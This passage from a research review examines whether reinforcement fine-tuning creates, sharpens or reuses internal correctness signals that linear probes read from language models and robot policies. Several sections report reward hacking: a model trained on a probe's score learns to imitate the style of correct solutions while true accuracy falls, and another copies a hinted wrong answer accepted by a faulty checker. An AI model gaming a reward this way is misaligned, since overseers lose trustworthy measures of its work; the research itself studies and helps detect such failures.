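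The rise of 0.045 within problems is smaller than the overall rise of 0.076, which suggests that differences between problems contributed to the overall gain. The tests used only the 218 to 244 problems with both right and wrong answers, and training changes which problems qualify. In a paired test, the probe also scored correct answers higher than wrong ones at both checkpoints (p < 10⁻⁷). This shows that both checkpoints contain a signal, but not that the signal is stronger at one of them.

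In 84% of the runs on the 406 problems, the tuned model wrote more than one answer, and sometimes its first answer was right and its last one wrong. As another test, Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a separate probe at the token that opens an answer, with an AUROC of 0.920, and compared the probe's average score at the first and last answers.

| First answer → last answer | Runs | Probe at first answer | Probe at last answer |
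|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2,983 | 0.874 | 0.823 |
| Right → wrong | 490 | 0.856 | 0.154 |
| Wrong → right | 150 | 0.156 | 0.580 |
| Wrong → wrong | 1,835 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

When the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the score fell almost to the level of runs with no right answer. The signal therefore tracks the answer the model is about to write, rather than whether it solved the puzzle earlier. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as evidence against the idea that reward training teaches a model to withhold the right answer, but the result only rules out a hidden signal that this probe could detect. The probe also tracks corrections less well than mistakes, since its average score was only 0.580 when the model started with a wrong answer and ended with a right one.

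The repeated answers are partly an artefact of the evaluation, which let the model keep writing after its first answer. During training, sampling stopped at that point, so the reward never covered any later text.

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the main measurement with Qwen2.5-1.5B, after their own supervised tuning and 100 steps of RLOO. The AUROC at the end of the reasoning was 0.974. This confirms that the signal is strong in the larger model after training, but they don't give a score from before reinforcement learning that would show whether training strengthened it. Repeated answers occurred in only 0.075% of runs at that size, too few to rerun the test with changed answers.

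### How much of the rise needs a new probe?

A probe fitted on the supervised checkpoint reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the tuned model's hidden states, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted on the tuned model itself. This direction of transfer is the relevant one for the reuse hypothesis because the first probe was fitted without any data from the tuned model.

In the same set of figures, which differ slightly from the cross-validated ones above, the old probe's AUROC on its own checkpoint was 0.912:

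| Probe fitted on | Tested before RL | Tested after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before RL | 0.912 | 0.953 |
| Checkpoint after RL | not given | 0.982 |

The total rise is 0.070. The old probe accounts for 0.041 (about 59%) without refitting, and the new probe adds the other 0.029. Most of the rise therefore comes from the old direction in the hidden states, which separates the tuned model's right and wrong answers better than it separated the supervised model's.

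This could happen in two ways. Training may have moved the hidden states for right and wrong answers further apart along the old direction. Or the tuned model may write clearer reasoning, with a finished equation when it succeeds and an obvious dead end when it fails, which would make the outcome easier for any model to predict. Running the supervised model over the tuned model's traces would help distinguish the two. If the supervised model's hidden states also gave an AUROC near 0.95, the change in the text would explain most of the old probe's gain.

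By the definitions of the three hypotheses, the result looks like mild sharpening from a strong starting point, mostly along an existing direction. It can't support creation by reward, since a probe already scored above 0.9 on the supervised checkpoint. Using the new probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, and the old probe was nearly as useful, with a gain 1.8 percentage points smaller.

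### Does the model use the direction that the probe found?

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested this by steering the tuned model. At the end of the reasoning, they added the probe's direction to the hidden state at layer 16, let the model write its answer and measured accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of the same size. Without steering, the model solved 57.7% of 97 test cases.

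| Steering strength | Accuracy with random direction | Accuracy with probe direction | Effect of using the probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | 63.9% | 56.7% | 7.2 points lower |
| Medium (1.0) | 57.7% | 59.8% | 2.1 points higher |
| High (2.0) | 54.6% | 51.5% | 3.1 points lower |

Pushing towards "correct" had no clear effect, but the experiment could have missed an effect of ten points. With 97 cases, the standard error of each difference is about seven points if we treat the two groups as independent.

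The test also comes late. If the reasoning already contains the equation, the model only has to copy it, and raising its estimate of success shouldn't correct a wrong equation. A success signal would be more useful earlier, when the model decides whether to keep an equation or look for another. Steering at that point and counting retries would test reuse better than measuring accuracy after the reasoning has ended.

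### What happens when training rewards the probe's score?

In the runs described so far, the reward came from a program that checks the equation, and the probe was only a measurement tool. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran RLOO with the probe's estimate of correctness as the only reward, once from the tuned checkpoint and once from the supervised one. They logged the program's result during these runs but did not use it in training.

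When training started from the tuned checkpoint, the probe's average score and the program's average score moved roughly together for about 30 steps, then diverged. Over 100 steps, the probe's score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the program's fell from 0.57 to 0.32. When training started from the supervised checkpoint, the scores diverged immediately. The probe's score again reached 0.99, while the program's fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

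The failure helps explain what the probe had been detecting. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stylistic markers, such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the answer. In the model trained on correct answers, the number of markers had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, so a probe could use style to predict correctness. When trained on the probe's score from the supervised checkpoint, the model learned to write in the style of a correct solution. Every answer then contained at least three of the markers, compared with 15% before, and the correlation with correctness dropped to 0.03.

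They then repeated the steering test on the model that had started from the tuned checkpoint. At medium strength, steering along the probe's direction now beat steering along a random one by 8.3 percentage points, and they suggest that optimisation had given the direction a causal role. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference was +4.1 points at low strength and −5.2 at high strength. The results show more clearly that a probe can remain accurate while training rewards the true outcome but fail when training rewards the probe's output.

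Even a nearly perfect probe may be detecting something obvious in the output. An informal experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on arithmetic, using a faulty checker that also accepted a particular wrong number given in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

On the trained model's answers, a linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Simply comparing the answer with the hint classified every case correctly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

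The faulty checker gave copied and correct answers the same reward, so this probe did not predict success as the training program defined it. The experiment also did not compare the probe's accuracy before and after training. The probe could read the label almost perfectly once the model had started to answer but barely just before, which shows that accuracy can depend sharply on position in the text.

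In a separate run of the same experiment with a correct checker, GRPO changed the weights by an average of only about 0.03%, but it changed the hidden states on identical text by up to about 25% in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deep hidden states roughly a hundred times less. The effect on a probe depends on whether the shift in hidden states affects the directions that separate right answers from wrong ones.

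### Refitting a probe as the model changes

A probe's score can still help training if it affects only the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed such a method but did not run it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* implements the same idea in POISE, which fits a small value probe to the model's hidden states throughout training.

For each prompt, POISE samples two answers. It summarises each one with three sets of numbers:

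- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt;
- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the reasoning;
- three measures of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, averaged over the whole response, the reasoning and the final answer.

For Qwen3-4B, this makes 5,123 numbers, from which a linear regression estimates the value at the prompt. Its training target is the reward of the other answer to the same prompt, so it doesn't learn to grade the answer whose hidden states it takes as input.

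POISE also computes each answer's advantage using the probe's prediction from the other answer's hidden states. Suppose the first answer is correct (reward 1) and the second is wrong (reward 0). If the probe predicts 0.7 from the second answer's hidden states, the first answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it predicts 0.6 from the first answer's hidden states, the second gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

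The swap matters because a baseline *b* leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the answer being updated. In that case, its contribution is

b·Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = b·∇Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the probe read the same answer that it was helping to score, it could give a high baseline to an answer that looked correct, and so reduce the reward for getting it right. In a test on mathematics problems, training with the swap reached an average score of 50.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.7% without it.

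The probe was already accurate before any training with POISE. On held-out mathematics problems, its predictions for Qwen3-4B had a Pearson correlation of 0.870 with success rates measured from eight answers. A separate critic, as large as the model itself and trained on the same data, reached 0.676. Across four models and five datasets, the probe's correlation ranged from 0.557 to 0.870 and was higher than the critic's in 18 of 20 cases. The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it could use a sampled answer while the critic received only the prompt.

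Most of the useful information came from the response. Hidden states from the reasoning alone gave a correlation of 0.821, compared with 0.569 for those from the prompt. Token uncertainty alone gave 0.780, and response length gave 0.494. The full probe reached 0.834 in this setting, so hidden states added only a little to token uncertainty.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tested the probe every 40 steps while Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Each test compared the probe's predictions with the model's success rate across eight new answers to each prompt. Both the average error and the correlation stayed stable, even though the model's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps before levelling off.

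A second measure used the answers sampled during training. For Qwen3-4B, the average error stayed between about 0.28 and 0.33, trending slightly upward. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, which had been through supervised and preference tuning but not RLVR, the error rose early in training and then stayed around 0.34 to 0.36 for most of the run. The model's average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.60.

These errors look large partly because of the target. If it is the reward of a single paired answer, as it is when POISE fits the probe, even a probe that predicts success rates perfectly will have large errors. For a problem with a success rate of *p*, predicting exactly *p* gives an average absolute error of p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.18 when *p* is 0.1. The error therefore depends on how many problems have intermediate success rates, as well as on the quality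 of the probe.

POISE updates the regression at every step, using the latest answers and a store of recent ones. Stable accuracy therefore shows that a linear probe could keep finding the value signal as the model changed, but it doesn't show that the original probe would still have worked. There is no sign that the signal sharpened or decayed in Qwen3-4B. This is more consistent with reinforcement fine-tuning reusing an existing signal than creating one, but Qwen3-4B had already been through post-training, so the signal could have developed then.

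The probe was also good enough to improve training. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks after POISE, compared with 56.4% after RLOO with two answers per prompt, where the baseline is the other answer's reward. The language model isn't trained on the probe's error, so any pressure to represent value more clearly is indirect, as in GRPO.

### Robot policies before and after reinforcement learning

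Success predictions can also be compared before and after training in models that control robots rather than write text. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The main model, π0.5, generates each short sequence of movements by refining random noise over several steps.

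The paper compares a checkpoint trained to imitate demonstrations with one trained further by PPO in simulation. It calls the earlier checkpoint "base", but that checkpoint has had supervised training on the tasks, so it corresponds to a language model after supervised fine-tuning.

Unlike an ordinary probe, the one Oh and colleagues built uses the directions in which reinforcement learning changed the network's shift vectors, which the network adds to its hidden states at each refining step. To find these directions, they subtracted the supervised checkpoint's shift vectors from the PPO checkpoint's. They then measured how far the hidden states lay along these directions, averaged the results over each whole attempt at a task, and fitted a logistic regression to predict success from the averages. They tested it on tasks that were not used for fitting.

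| Benchmark | AUROC before RL | AUROC after RL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.989 | 0.680 |
| ManiSkill | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| MetaWorld | 0.742 | 0.901 |

After reinforcement learning, the probe's AUROC was lower on four benchmarks and higher on MetaWorld. Three of the drops were small. On LIBERO-Goal, the tuned policy succeeded in 90.7% of attempts at the held-out tasks, so the probe had few failures to detect and its AUROC of 0.680 is imprecise. Changes in the outcomes could also explain part of the rise on MetaWorld, where overall success went from 42.8% to 69.2%. We can't tell from these figures alone how much the representation changed.

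The high scores before reinforcement learning are more informative. The supervised policy's hidden states already predicted success along directions derived from the later update. Oh and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning aligned with a structure that was already present. The scores would be strong evidence for such reuse if no other directions predicted success. Shuffling the labels brought the AUROC back to about 0.5, but that control doesn't test whether the same number of random directions would predict success equally well. In the Countdown study, a single random direction could reach 0.74.

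These probes also average hidden states over a whole attempt, including those from after the robot has dropped an object or completed the task. They are therefore partly detecting an outcome that has already happened, which is easier than forecasting it. This makes them more like a probe at the end of a model's reasoning than one at the end of the prompt.

Oh and colleagues did find that steering improved the tuned policy's success rate. They chose the single direction that best predicted success and moved the hidden state along it only when the state differed from the average for successful attempts. The success rate rose by 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points on all five benchmarks, while moving the state by the same amount in random directions gave little or no improvement.

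This differs from the null result on Countdown, but the Countdown direction came from a probe for correctness, while the robot direction came from a change that reinforcement learning had made to improve performance. Moving further along the robot direction may work like a little more training, without changing any internal estimate of success.

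## Is the reward responsible, or are longer reasoning and imitation enough?

Training on verifiable rewards also changes how long a model reasons and how often it finishes within its token limit. Many reasoning models have been trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, either before training on rewards or instead of it. The Countdown runs, for example, started from a checkpoint that had already gone through supervised tuning. Any of these differences could change how well a probe predicts success, so a higher probe score after training isn't enough to show that the reward caused the improvement.

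### A strong signal in models that learned by imitation

Zhang and colleagues found a strong correctness signal in models that were not themselves trained with a reward. Five of the six reasoning models they probed were R1-Distill models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers separated the intermediate answers in each trace by starting a new chunk at phrases such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively", which often begin a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. They tried linear probes and small neural networks on the last layer, and selected a linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

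One of their tables gives an AUROC of 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions, so their claim that every AUROC was above 0.7 is slightly overstated. The best score, above 0.9, came from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

The probes were also fairly well calibrated. Their expected calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations and at most 0.14. This error is the average gap between the probe's score and the share of answers that were right, measured across groups of answers with similar scores.

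The signal appeared before the model finished writing an answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, prediction accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through and 5% lower near the end. About 77% of the chunks in the training data had correct answers, so always predicting "correct" would be almost as accurate as the peak. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of the chunk is therefore better evidence than the accuracy. The early predictions may also rely on previous chunks, since a model that rechecks its work often reaches the same answer again.

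Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the same model's reasoning once the score for an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. The model had therefore kept reasoning after its answer could be identified as probably right from a probe's score. Imitation had either created or preserved the information that the probe decoded, but had not taught the model to make full use of it in deciding when to stop.

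The two 32-billion-parameter models allow a rough comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. The table shows macro F1, which averages how well a probe identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Problems | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) | QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| AIME | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| KnowLogic | 0.69 | 0.74 |

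The imitation model's probe did better on three of the four sets. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B classified almost every answer as correct and so missed most of the wrong ones. These scores don't support the idea that a strong signal requires reinforcement learning. They also don't show that reinforcement learning weakens the signal, because the two models wrote different traces and made different mistakes.

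The comparison with a non-reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a similar problem. That model writes short solutions, so Zhang and colleagues treated each solution as one chunk. For a closer match, they also tested the R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe on final answers alone. The Instruct model's probe still did much worse, but the distilled model's text contains more checking, which could make correctness easier to detect. Running the Instruct model over the distilled model's traces would help separate the effect of the text from that of the weights.

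The R1-Distill results show that a model can have a strong correctness signal without being rewarded directly, but they don't rule out an indirect effect. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rewards, and its traces may contain habits those rewards encouraged, such as checking an answer a second way. To test this, researchers could train a model to imitate long reasoning from a teacher that was never trained with reinforcement learning.

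### Longer reasoning and predictions from the prompt

Imitating long reasoning doesn't seem to help a probe that predicts success before the model answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes on four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with these AUROCs:

| Version | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Instruct | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Math | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The distilled model scored lowest on both sets, slightly below the base model. This may be because it can detect a mistake and start over, which would make its success depend less on the question and more on what happens during the attempt. Success would then be harder to predict from the prompt but easier to predict from the trace.

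These four versions aren't successive stages of one training run, and they had different token limits, such as 3,000 for the Math version and 32,768 for the distilled one. The base model's probe scored 0.77, but it might have been detecting little more than the question's wording, since a classifier that used only the words in the question scored 0.76 to 0.77 on MATH for the Qwen2.5-Math models.

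GPT-OSS-20B offers a cleaner test of reasoning length, because its effort setting changes how long it reasons but not its weights. At higher effort, success on the AMC competition problems became harder to predict, but human difficulty did not. The strength of the correlation between the predictions of success and the human ratings also fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Longer reasoning can therefore weaken the link between a model's own success and human-rated difficulty without further training.

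It's less clear that the hidden states contain less information about success at high effort. A model that uses only the words in the question lost accuracy too:

| Effort | AMC accuracy (majority of 5) | Probe's correlation with success rate | Word model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.3% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 77.8% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 83.7% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The questions were worded the same at every setting, so the word model must have declined because the labels changed. The probe's lead over the word model stayed between 0.15 and 0.19, which suggests that success became harder to predict from any source, perhaps because fewer problems remained difficult for the language model and the labels were noisy.

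Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the average AUROC for predicting whether a majority vote would be right fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The results for each test set tell a different story:

| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The score didn't fall on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems. AIME accounts for about four-fifths of the drop in the average. At high effort the model got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked the two failures.

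The same two failures explain why a small neural network seemed to recover the signal at high effort, with an average of 0.76. It scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on both larger sets, so the average is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes the signal readable only with a nonlinear probe.

GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more on problems that people find hard, including some that it could solve easily. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that length reflects human difficulty more than the model's risk of failure. But in their data, longer answers were more often wrong, and this link strengthened as reasoning effort increased. So length could still explain part of a success prediction.

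### How much of the accuracy gain is finishing in time?

A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer usually scores zero, even if its reasoning was going well. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured how much this matters by comparing 20 released models with the checkpoints their reinforcement learning started from. Those checkpoints already wrote long reasoning, so none of them is a base model.

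Let *f* be the share of answers that finish within the token limit and *q* the share of finished answers that are correct. The success rate is *f* × *q*. If 0 marks the earlier checkpoint and 1 the tuned one, the change splits into two parts:

f₁q₁ − f₀q₀ = (f₁ − f₀)·q₁ + f₀·(q₁ − q₀)

The first part is the effect of finishing more often. The second, which Yang calls reliability, is the effect of being right more often after finishing. Yang also separates out a third part, reach, for problems where one model succeeds although the other finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong.

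With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability changes. The share was 71% on physics problems and 92% on MATH-500. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Many of the earlier checkpoints only needed a higher token limit. On problems where a tuned model finished more often and scored higher than the earlier checkpoint with 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the earlier checkpoint's accuracy from 44% to 80%. The tuned model scored 68% with 4,000 tokens.

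Finishing mattered much less when the earlier checkpoint already had enough tokens to finish most answers. In 16 of the 20 pairs, that checkpoint finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the token limit used in training. For those pairs, reliability added an average of 3.2 percentage points and finishing added only 0.2. In the other four, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2.

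This affects success probes because their labels usually count an unfinished answer as wrong. Suppose half the questions need short reasoning and half need long reasoning, and a probe detects only which kind a question is. Whenever the model finishes, it has an 80% chance of being right.

| | Finishes short questions | Finishes long questions | Overall success | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
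| Before tuning | 100% | 40% | 56% | 0.74 |
| After tuning | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.50 |

The overall finishing rate rises from 70% to 100%, so the formula gives a finishing effect of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, which is the whole gain. Before tuning, the probe can predict success only because it predicts which answers will run out of tokens. After tuning, none do, so the probe can no longer predict success, even if the hidden states haven't changed.

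Tuning can also have the opposite effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, which writes short answers. Reinforcement learning made the answers longer, and the share that finished within a 2,000-token limit fell from 98% to 65%. Information about length that hardly predicted success before tuning could therefore predict it well afterwards, which could be mistaken for a success signal created by reinforcement learning.

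Length still has some influence when both models are given more tokens. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all the models it tested, even well below the maximum length. Length also differs between right and wrong answers to the same question. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On those problems, wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,910 for the 7B version.

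Length also affects measurements of hidden states. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) studied the path that hidden states follow as a model writes. Without a correction for length, the measurements mixed the effect of a problem's difficulty with that of a longer answer. After the correction, the paths of reasoning models still differed from those of matched instruction-tuned models, most clearly in competitive programming and less so in mathematics and logic.

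A fair comparison would record whether each answer was right, wrong or unfinished, then fit one probe to predict whether an answer finishes and another to predict whether a finished answer is correct. Yang's comparison of reliability on matched problems suggests a stricter test that uses only problems on which both models finished at least seven of their eight attempts.

The probe should also have to beat a baseline that includes the answer's length so far and the question's difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to such a baseline across questions, but they helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

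Zhang and colleagues discarded answers that exceeded 30,000 tokens. This prevents a probe from scoring well just by predicting which answers would go unfinished, but it also removes some of the hardest problems. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, only 25 of the 30 AIME problems remained.

Zhang and colleagues' method of dividing traces could cause another problem in a before-and-after study, because it uses "wait" to mark a new chunk. In a small experiment, Yang used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics. The model's success on new problems rose from 16% to 26% because it finished more often, and its use of words such as "wait" and "actually" fell by half. The same training would therefore change how many answers each trace contributes.

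Correctness labels can also depend on formatting. Yang examined 40 problems that a tuned model got right more often than its earlier checkpoint did. On 12 of them, the answers marked right and wrong differed only in their form or in how the checker graded them. A probe could improve on such problems by detecting whether the model will format its answer acceptably.

### Training without correctness feedback

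Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates a model on its own answers, which might change its hidden states even if the rewards contained no useful information. To control for this, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards that were independent of the question, the answer and everything earlier in training.

They proved that such rewards carry no information about correctness:

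I(R; C | H, X) = 0

*R* is the reward, *C* is whether the answer is correct, *H* is the training history and *X* is the question. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof compares two hypothetical training runs that use the same random draws but different answer checkers. Neither run depends on its checker, so both produce the same model.

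Random rewards can still produce updates. If coin tosses assign the rewards and four of eight answers receive a 1, GRPO favours those four over the others. Ignoring clipping, the first update is zero when averaged over all possible tosses, but a particular set of tosses can push the model in some direction. Later answers come from the changed model, so separate runs can produce very different models.

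At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B solved 2.5% of a set of generated school mathematics problems. True rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint, which had some training on more task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

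Another experiment suggests that the improvement depends partly on the prompt. Mao and colleagues trained with random rewards on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Random updates may sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that the instruction already elicits, though Mao and colleagues note that the model may only be learning a better way to produce answers.

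The random-reward experiments measured accuracy and did not train probes to predict success, but their method could provide the missing control for a probing study. If random and true rewards improved a probe equally on the same text and labels, the improvement would not require correctness feedback. If only true rewards improved it, the information in the reward would matter. The labels must be the same because the two kinds of reward can lead to very different success rates.

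Researchers would also have to include every random-reward run or choose among them without looking at accuracy. If they kept only the most accurate runs, they would be using the answer checker to select the model, so correctness information would still affect the result.

Update sizes are harder to match. True rewards produce no update on questions that the model always solves or always fails, but random rewards usually do. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers in each group would keep the update sizes closer, but it would also reveal which questions have mixed results, so the proof would no longer apply.

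### An experiment with four arms

An experiment to separate these effects would start with identical copies of one checkpoint and treat them in four ways:

| Arm | Training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | The signal that already existed |
| Imitation | Supervised tuning on answers from the true-reward model | The effect of learning to write similar reasoning, without a direct reward |
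| Random reward | Reinforcement learning with coin-toss rewards | The effect of updating the model on its own answers without correctness feedback |
| True reward | Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers | The combined effect of those updates and correctness feedback |

The three trained arms should use the same questions, token limit and number of updates. The imitation arm should learn from the true-reward model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, because removing the wrong ones would itself give the imitation arm feedback about correctness.

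Researchers would fit new probes in every arm at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning trace. They would compare the arms first on identical text with identical labels, then on each model's own answers. If the imitation arm matched the true-reward arm, learning to write that kind of reasoning would be enough to explain the improvement. If the true-reward arm did better than all the others on identical text, that would be the clearest evidence that direct correctness feedback improves the signal.

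Starting from a base model would also show whether the signal existed before any tuning, but the model must already solve a reasonable share of the problems. OLMo-2-7B starts at 2.5% accuracy, so 1,000 questions would yield only about 25 correct answers for fitting and testing a probe. Each training condition would also need several runs. With random rewards, half of the runs from one OLMo-2 checkpoint improved greatly, so a single run could make the control look very effective or almost useless.

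## Where in the network does the signal sit, and does tuning move it?

A probe reads one layer at one token position, so its score can fall because tuning moved the success signal elsewhere. The probes in the Countdown study read only layer 16. If the signal had moved to layer 20, researchers couldn't have told from those probes whether it had moved or been lost. To locate a signal, researchers need a grid of probes across layers and token positions, or one probe whose inputs they remove step by step.

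### Probing every layer and position

The usual method is to fit a separate probe for each combination of layer and position. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for a 40-layer model on multi-turn tasks. Its probes read the last token the model wrote after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. These sixteen probes can locate a signal only to within about ten layers.

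The same study compares the probes with a baseline that uses only token position and the number of turns. Comparing a model before and after tuning would require that baseline at every position, because the tuned model may have written much more by turn 5. The researchers also give the probe a feature that already encodes the outcome. If the probe couldn't decode the outcome from that feature, a low score at some layer would point to a broken method rather than a missing signal.

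Probes on neighbouring layers often score almost the same. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so information from an early layer remains available later unless another layer overwrites it. The best-scoring layer is therefore an unstable measure of where the signal sits. Suppose that twelve middle layers are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Probing once before tuning and once after would pick different layers 11 times out of 12, and the two picks would be about four layers apart on average, so the signal would seem to move even if tuning had changed nothing.

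The full curve of probe scores by layer is more informative than the best layer alone. The earliest layer where a probe gets close to its best score is also more informative, because the model must have computed the information by then. Researchers can test whether a shift after tuning is larger than chance by resampling the questions many times and refitting the probes for both checkpoints on each sample.

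The map also depends on the type of probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that linear probes and small neural networks predicted human-rated difficulty about equally well, so linear probes should be enough to locate that signal. But if tuning made a signal nonlinear at some layer, linear probes would miss it there even though the information was still present.

### Pruning a probe's inputs

A grid of probes shows which hidden states contain a signal, but not which of the thousands of numbers in each state carry it. Xu and colleagues narrowed the signal down to less than 1% of the numbers in a state. They call each number a neuron and, by analogy with neuroscience, call those that best predict value "value neurons". They mainly studied the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-SimpleRL-Zoo, which had been trained with RLVR.

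Their value probe is a neural network with 1,024 hidden units. They trained it by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which compares each prediction with the next one. If V(s_t) is the prediction after *t* tokens, the errors are:

- δ = γ·V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}) while the answer continues
- δ = r − V(s_T) at the end, where *r* is the reward

Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. The discount γ is 0.99999, so discounting makes little difference over a thousand tokens. If the probe predicts 0.40 after one token and 0.55 after the next, the error is about 0.15. If its last prediction for a correct answer is 0.90, the error is 0.10.

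Xu and colleagues chose TD learning because a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. But their main test uses the prediction at the end of the prompt, where the probe can only use information from the question, and TD learning doesn't stop it from relying on length or topic.

Pruning the probe meant adding up the absolute weights that connect each input to the hidden units and removing the inputs with the smallest totals. In the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping 1% leaves about 36 of the 3,584 inputs. At layers 2 to 4 of the 14-billion-parameter model, pruning didn't noticeably lower the AUROC on two sets of maths problems. AUROC was similarly stable for coding, for instruction following and at other layers.

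A flat curve shows that a few neurons are enough to make the prediction. But many of the other 99% may carry the same information, so a random 1% might do nearly as well. One could test this by fitting new probes on random sets of neurons and on the 99% that pruning removed, but Xu and colleagues report neither test.

Ranking inputs by weight can also be misleading, because an input's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. A neuron with a weight of 2 that varies by 0.1 changes the sum by only 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 that varies by 10 changes it by 5. This method would still prune the second neuron first. The value probe takes hidden states without rescaling them, so differences in scale could affect which neurons the method keeps.

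### How well do value neurons predict success?

Before the model answers, value neurons predict success only moderately well. The table compares their AUROCs with those from question length alone, on MATH500 and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | MATH500, value neurons | MATH500, length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
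| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Value neurons averaged 0.67 and question length 0.62. The linear method of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which uses the whole hidden state, averaged 0.60. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than value neurons on both sets.

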